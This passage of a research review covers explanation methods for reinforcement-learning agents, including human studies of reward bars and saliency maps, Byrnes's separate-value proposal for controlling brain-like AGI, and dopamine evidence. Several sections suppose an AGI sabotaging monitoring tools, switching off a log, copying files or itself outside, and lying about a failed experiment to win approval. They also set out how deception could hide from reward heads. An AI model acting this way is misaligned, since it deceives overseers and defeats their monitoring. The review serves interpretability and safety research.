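The combination did significantly better than bars or videos alone in both studies, while the difference between bars and videos was not significant. The second study always showed the combination last, so practice could have improved its results, but the first study did not have this problem and gave almost the same result.

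Part of the gain may have come from the extra bars in the combined version. It showed reward bars for both the chosen action and the alternative, while people who got reward bars without video saw them only for the chosen action. A tall bar doesn't explain the choice if the rejected action's bar is equally tall, as with the delivery robot's reward for staying on duty. A group with both sets of bars and no video would have separated the effect of the extra bars from that of the video.

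#### Choosing among four goals

Towers and colleagues tested other kinds of explanation. They trained one Ms. Pac-Man agent to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life quickly. One hundred people then tried to match explanations to goals, with a 25 percent chance of guessing right.

| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
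| Forecast of total reward for each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% |

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For instance, people most often mistook the agent that was trying to die for one that was eating dots. SARFA was the best method for explaining an action's advantage in Huber and colleagues' benchmark, so a method can do relatively well on technical tests and still produce maps that mislead people about an agent's aims.

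The reward forecast mainly helped people identify the agent whose goal was to die, which they did 50.5 percent of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign. The other goals all produced positive numbers, and accuracy for them was close to chance. Separate bars for dots, pills and ghosts might have helped people tell those goals apart, but Towers and colleagues did not test this.

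### Finding a fault

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a failure, which is a visibly bad decision, from a fault, which is the mistaken reasoning behind it. An agent can have a fault without failing.

The strategy-game agent in the experiment by Anderson and colleagues had such a fault. Its heads predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly forts even when it attacked an enemy. The trained agent never attacked a friend if it had another choice, but its values still reflected random moves from training, as drSARSA's did in the gold example. Eight participants described the fault, all of whom had seen reward bars. A split this uneven would be unlikely by chance, but the researchers picked it out afterwards from 18 categories of comment. The other 54 people who saw the bars did not mention the fault.

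Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent became reckless when it was about to die. Of the 15 people who mentioned this, 10 had seen the maps.

Other explanations have had mixed results in studies that asked people to diagnose failures. *ACTER* (2024) showed people crashes by a simulated highway car, along with changes to its earlier actions. These explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures.

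Khanna and colleagues had more success by changing how people used an explanation. Their agent played Tug of War by searching through possible future moves, and every participant could inspect the search. Some also followed a review procedure adapted from the US Army, in which they wrote down what they thought should happen, what did happen and why. People who followed the procedure were almost six times as likely to find any given fault. Dodge and colleagues report that these participants filed 13.2 problem reports on average, compared with 6.3 for the others, and that a larger share of their reports were correct. The explanation was a search tree, so the result is not direct evidence about Q-values, but it suggests that people given only a chart may miss faults that the chart shows.

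### Confidence, and who took part

People often misjudged how well they had understood the explanations. In the study by Towers and colleagues, participants were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, but only 24 percent of those answers were right. Confidence was more informative for the training videos, where accuracy rose from 49 percent for neutral answers to 60 percent for very confident ones. For all four types of explanation, participants' ratings of how easy and understandable the explanations were did not track their accuracy. The study had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show whether the explanations caused the overconfidence.

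The studies of reward bars found a similar gap between how people rated explanations and how much the explanations helped them. Amitai and colleagues measured average confidence of about 4 out of 5 for all three explanations of individual decisions, even though accuracy differed by more than 20 points. In their second study, 53 percent of participants ranked the combination last, although it had helped them most. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment by Septon and colleagues, people who saw only HIGHLIGHTS videos were about as satisfied as people with reward bars but gave fewer correct answers. A designer who chose an explanation by asking users which they liked could easily pick a less helpful one.

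All of these experiments used games or simple simulators, with three to six reward bars shown per action. Anderson and colleagues doubt that their display would scale to games with hundreds of possible actions. The participants were mostly students or paid online workers with little knowledge of AI, while many of the proposed uses are for engineers. The evidence about engineers consists mainly of faults that developers found by using their own tools, without a comparison group.

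The experiments also left out several of the explanations that researchers have worked hardest to justify. The saliency maps came from methods that alter the input and measure how the output changes, so the results don't cover Shapley values or integrated gradients. None of the studies of reward bars showed people an RDX or an MSX. In the strategy game, an RDX would have needed only six bars to compare two actions, and an MSX often fewer, which might have reduced the overload that participants reported.

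## Separate value outputs in proposals for brain-like AI

*Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (Byrnes, 2021) proposes separate value outputs for artificial general intelligence (AGI) built to learn and decide as the human brain does. AGI here means AI that can do things like invent technologies and run complex projects. People could follow most of the agents described so far by watching them play or drive, but an AGI's reasoning might be far harder to follow. Nobody has built such a system, and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, labelled the post brainstorming. However, his proposal is nearly the same as reward decomposition, so results from existing agents can test parts of it.

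### One value for each reward

In Byrnes's model of the brain, a person chooses among thoughts much as a greedy agent chooses among actions. A thought can be a plan, a memory or an intention to move. A thought's value is the brain's prediction of how much reward the thought will lead to. A thought persists and guides behaviour if it has a higher value than the alternatives.

The value alone shows very little about the thought. Byrnes imagines an AGI thinking about its own thinking. It might be planning to sabotage the tools its programmers use to monitor it, or improving its reasoning in a way they would welcome. In both cases, the programmers would see only that the thought has a high value.

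He assumes that programmers would add up many rewards with different meanings, such as one for predicting speech sounds and others for following particular commands. They would give the AGI a vector with one entry per reward, rather than only the total. The AGI would then learn a separate value for each entry by temporal-difference (TD) learning, the same kind of update that trains Q-heads. Each entry's reward prediction error is the gap between its target and its old estimate. The AGI would compare two thoughts by adding up each one's values.

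Policy learning, which determines what thoughts occur to the AGI, works as it does in an ordinary system. The AGI adds the prediction errors from all channels and uses the sum to make the current thought more or less likely to recur. Every channel learns from the thought that came next, so all the values describe the same policy. This avoids the mismatch between heads that made the HRA agent wait forever.

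Byrnes gives the example of an AGI with separate rewards for following yesterday's command and last week's. Suppose programmers told it last week to keep spending low, and yesterday to finish an analysis quickly. It is using one computer and considers renting fifty more.

| Thought | Yesterday's command | Last week's command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using one computer | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rent fifty more | 7 | −2 | 5 |

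The AGI prefers to rent the computers, and its programmers can see that yesterday's command is the reason. The difference between the rows is an RDX of +6 for yesterday's command and −4 for last week's.

### Dropping a reward at once

Byrnes also wanted programmers to be able to change an AGI's motives immediately. If they withdrew yesterday's command, they could leave its column out of the sum. The totals would become 2 and −2, and the AGI would no longer prefer to rent the computers. The programmers could also change the weights, or take the minimum over the columns, although a minimum has the problems described earlier.

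With a single value, the change would take much longer. Byrnes imagines that someone magically loses all pleasure in being admired. They might soon stop telling jokes, but if they became a football fan only to fit in with friends, they might keep watching for months. The same delay occurs in simple TD learning. Suppose a reward of 10 comes at the end of a chain of five steps, with no discounting and a learning rate of 1. If the programmers remove the reward, the first run corrects only the value of the last step, the second run corrects the step before it, and the first step keeps its value of 10 until the fifth run. With separate values, all the predictions of that reward are in one column, which the programmers can drop at once.

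The other columns still predict the rewards the AGI would receive under its old policy, so the new totals can differ from those of an AGI retrained without the dropped reward. Byrnes overstates the effect when he writes that the AGI would calculate as if that reward had never existed.

Old habits would also persist, because the policy doesn't change immediately. The person in Byrnes's example would still think of jokes and might sometimes tell one automatically, but Byrnes expects they would find the idea unappealing as soon as they considered it. He thinks the proposal could still be part of a system for controlling an AGI, because an AGI is mainly dangerous when it devises new plans, and planning would almost certainly involve consulting its values. The argument is weaker for harmful routines. If an AGI had often copied files to an outside server to please a user, it might do so again from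 habit, without making any comparison that the new weights could affect.

#### Model-based planning

One commenter replied that the slow adjustment is a problem only for model-free learning, which stores values without a model of what actions lead to. A model-based agent could look ahead, see that admiration no longer brings reward, and change its plans immediately. Psychologists use this difference to study mice in mazes. If the reward at the end changes and a mouse must reach it several times before choosing differently, the mouse is probably relying on stored values.

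Byrnes didn't fully agree, mainly because both terms cover many different designs. The objection holds for an agent that can plan as far ahead as the reward. If an agent looks ten steps ahead and uses a stored value for everything later, it will still count a reward that used to arrive at step twenty. Separate values would help such an agent too.

#### Successor features

Other commenters pointed to successor features, which Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. The method writes each reward as a weighted sum of features, $\phi_i$, such as food eaten or water drunk. The Q-value then splits in the same way:

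$$r = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,\psi_i^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The successor feature $\psi_i^{\pi}$ is the discounted total of feature *i* that the agent expects under policy π. If each feature is the reward from one channel, the successor features are the channel Q-values. Barreto and colleagues wanted an agent whose goal changes, as when a hungry animal becomes thirsty, to reuse what it had already learned. Only the weights on the features change, so the agent can immediately calculate what an old policy is worth for the new goal.

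They also partly overcame the limits of a fixed policy, with a method called generalized policy improvement. The agent stores several policies, each with its own successor features, and takes the action with the highest Q-value under any of them. If no estimated Q-value is wrong by more than ε, the resulting policy π satisfies

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

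With exact estimates, the new policy is at least as good as every stored one. If the estimates are off by up to 0.1, it can be worse than the best stored policy by at most 2 points when γ is 0.9 and at most 20 points when γ is 0.99.

The method would help the agent that had gold one step to its left and treasure three steps to its right. When the gold stopped counting, the values learned under its gold-seeking policy gave it no reason to go right. If the agent had also stored a treasure-seeking policy, with values of 7.29 for going right and 0 for going left, it would go right without retraining. But this requires a suitable stored policy, and learning many policies brings back a problem that Byrnes wanted to avoid.

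### A few percent or several times the cost

Byrnes estimated that separate values would add only a few percent to the computation the system needs, because a network with 20 value outputs instead of one needs few extra connections. He made a similar argument about the brain, where he believes that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, store the values, and that the relevant part has roughly a hundredth of the volume of the neocortex.

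He estimated that separate policies would require several times the resources, because an AGI would have to learn different sequences of thoughts and actions for each reward. He compared this to building several neocortices in parallel, and he saw little extra safety benefit in separating the policies.

Byrnes also wrote that splitting the values would leave the system's behaviour unchanged. This is true for values in a table, because the separate TD updates add up to the ordinary update for the total, but it is not generally true for a network whose heads share layers. MacGlashan and colleagues' first version with separate heads learned clearly worse than an ordinary agent, and resolving the conflicts between heads made training several times slower.

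Those networks were small, so the extra outputs would take a smaller share of the compute in an AGI. The share spent on resolving conflicts might not shrink as much, because the method needs a separate gradient for each head. A few percent is therefore a reasonable estimate for the outputs themselves, but it may be much too low for training them well.

### Which concept carries the value

Suppose the AGI's plan has three parts: rent the computers, divide the work among them, and switch off a log that slows everything down. The value of 7 for yesterday's command doesn't show how much each part contributes. Shapley values or integrated gradients could divide the 7 among the concepts in the thought, just as they divide a Q-value among features. If renting the computers and dividing the work contributed 1 point each, and switching off the log contributed 5, the programmers would have good reason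 to find out what the log recorded.

Attributing a thought's value to its concepts would be harder than attributing value to a game-playing agent's inputs. Removing a concept can leave a thought that makes no sense, such as dividing work among computers that the AGI hasn't rented. The attribution would then depend on the values of thoughts that never occur, which is the same problem as off-manifold sampling.

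The concepts would also have no labels, because the AGI would learn them from experience. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes gives four reasons not to rely on people being able to interpret them. Some may be impossible to describe, like the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charismatic. Even if careful study could explain one concept, there would be millions. They would keep changing as the AGI learned, and a company that kept pausing its AGI to study them might lose out to a less careful competitor. He still supports interpretability research as one part of a safety plan. Reward channels avoid the labelling problem because programmers define them in advance, but attribution to concepts still has it.

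A correct attribution can also identify a concept that has nothing to do with earning the reward. In Byrnes's account, the brain gives credit to whatever thought is active when a reward arrives. Someone who wins a prize while thinking about their lucky underwear might therefore credit the underwear. Attribution would correctly show that thinking of the underwear raises their expectation of winning, although the underwear has no effect on the result.

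#### Thought Assessors

Byrnes later developed the separate values into what he calls Thought Assessors. These are predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, that score each thought. Each one learns to predict a different signal, such as a sweet taste, crying or the release of a stress hormone. Circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine these scores with information about the body, such as hunger, and keep or reject the thought. In an AGI, programmers would write the combining rule, which might be a weighted average whose weights they could change at any time.

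The design resembles embedded self-prediction (ESP) in that the predictions don't have to be about rewards. The main difference is that ESP learns its combining function, so it needs integrated gradients to explain the result. With a weighted average written by a programmer, each prediction's contribution would be its value multiplied by its weight.

Byrnes calls the scores "ersatz interpretability" because they cover only questions that someone chose in advance. They could still be useful when nobody understands a thought. For example, if a habit of reasoning helps the AGI prove theorems that help it fix code that people asked for, the scores could show which reward ultimately made the habit valuable. He also suggests recording how value spreads from one concept to another, such as from checking Twitter to reaching for a phone. This record would add some of the detail the scores lack, but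 the idea is speculative and he doesn't know whether it could work.

### One approval channel for honesty and deception

A channel can distinguish two plans only if its reward differs between them. Suppose an AGI has a single channel for human approval and has just run a failed experiment. It expects 5 points for reporting the failure honestly. If it reports a made-up success, it expects 8 points if people believe the lie and −10 if they catch it, and there is a 10 percent chance that they will. The expected approval for lying is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 10, or 6.2, so the AGI lies. The chart shows only that this plan should earn 1.2 points more approval.

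A separate channel for the penalty would help a little. The RDX for lying would then be +2.2 for praise and −1 for the penalty, which might alert someone. But the expected penalty shown in the chart would shrink as the AGI got better at hiding the lie, and it would be zero if the AGI were certain that nobody would find out.

Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design* that if a reward depends only on what people can observe, a penalty for lying is in effect a penalty for being caught lying. He predicts that AI trained on such rewards will eventually scheme, meaning it will pretend to cooperate while looking for opportunities to do serious harm. That prediction depends on several assumptions about future AI. The limit on what a head can show is much more certain, because the head learns to predict only the penalties the AGI actually receives.

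He thinks human social instincts partly avoid the problem because some rewards depend on thoughts. For example, people feel pride when they imagine a friend would approve of them. Programmers who wanted to penalise an intention to deceive would first need a reliable way to detect it, and they couldn't do that from the reward head alone.

The values may also be wrong for plans unlike anything the AGI has tried. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug although taking it would be highly rewarding. Their learned values differ from the reward they would receive. TD learning normally corrects such errors after the action, but that would be too late if the AGI's plan were to copy itself to other computers or edit its own reward.

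These problems apply to Byrnes's opening example. Sabotaging the monitoring tools and improving its reasoning could both help the AGI carry out yesterday's command, so both thoughts could have a high value in the same column. Byrnes hoped only to make the values "less than totally useless" for interpretability, and separate channels would achieve that when different motives earn different rewards.

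### Whether the brain has separate values

In August 2021 Byrnes added a note to his post saying he now believed the brain does more or less what he had proposed. This is a conjecture. Much of the relevant evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release when a reward is better than expected. In the standard account, these neurons all signal one overall prediction error. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* supports a version of this view, in which the error measures how much the animal subjectively values the reward.

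*Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward and adds them up, as in reward decomposition, with the animal's current needs as the weights. The proposal starts from an experiment in which rats learned that one lever signalled sugar juice and another signalled extremely salty water. When the rats were short of salt for the first time in their lives, they immediately approached the salt lever. An animal with a single stored value for each lever would have avoided the salt lever until it tasted the salt again.

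Model-based planning could also explain the rats' behaviour. Millidge and colleagues object that planning takes more computation. They add that researchers usually attribute planning to the cortex, but fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to their needs.

To test the model, they reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey that saw signals for juice or banana. In seven neurons, the response to value depended on the type of reward. None of 1,000 random shuffles of the reward labels produced as many. Most of the neurons seemed to carry a mixture of the two prediction errors. A simulated network could still learn from such mixtures to value each reward according to need. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because it comes from one animal.

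Evidence from mice is mixed on whether dopamine neurons respond separately to food and water. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022) put water or liquid food directly into the stomach. Different dopamine neurons tracked the two, and a neuron's response to one was unrelated to its response to the other. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) used sounds that signalled food or water. Both sounds activated 62 percent of the neurons in thirsty mice and 72 percent in hungry mice, and neurons that responded strongly to one sound tended to respond strongly to the other.

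The experiment with sounds is closer to Byrnes's model, because a sound, like a thought, can predict a reward before it arrives. Its results are evidence against separate dopamine channels for food and water, though the brain could still store separate values elsewhere. Mamaligas and colleagues also found that hunger increased responses to the food sound, and that artificially activating hunger neurons did the same without affecting responses to the water sound. This fits a model that weights separate values by need, but it also fits a single signal of subjective value, because food is worth more to a hungry mouse.

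Dopamine neurons may differ for reasons other than separate rewards. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* describes a model in which they calculate prediction errors from different sensory features, so the brain would divide its signals by input instead of by reward. *Correctness is its own reward* lists other theories, including one in which different neurons track different parts of the range of possible rewards. However, *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors* reports that dopamine neurons respond when one expected reward replaces another of equal value, which would not be expected if they carried only a single value signal. *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* uses a model to show that dopamine could carry several errors at once, but whether the brain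 uses them this way is untested.

#### Agents with separate needs

Simulations can test whether separate values would be useful to an animal, but they can't show that animals have them. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares two agents that had to keep four internal levels, such as food and water, close to a target. One agent had a single network and a combined reward. The other had a smaller network for each need and chose actions by adding up the networks' Q-values. Both agents had about 1.09 million parameters.

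With almost no random exploration, the modular agent did as well as the best single-network agents did after a long period of random exploration. The researchers suggest that pursuing one need automatically provides exploration for the others. Halfway through training, they fixed one internal level at an unfamiliar value. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while the single network lost control of them and did not clearly recover. A later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, reports that modular agents also did better in various other environments.

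The agents in the first comparison differed in their rewards as well as their number of networks. They earned rewards for reducing a measure of need, but each used a different measure. When all four levels are 3 points from their targets, the combined measure is 18, while the separate measures add up to 36. Some of the modular agent's advantage could therefore come from its reward. Each of its networks also learned as if it alone would control the next action, as in HRA, so the separate values could be poor explanations even when the agent behaved well.
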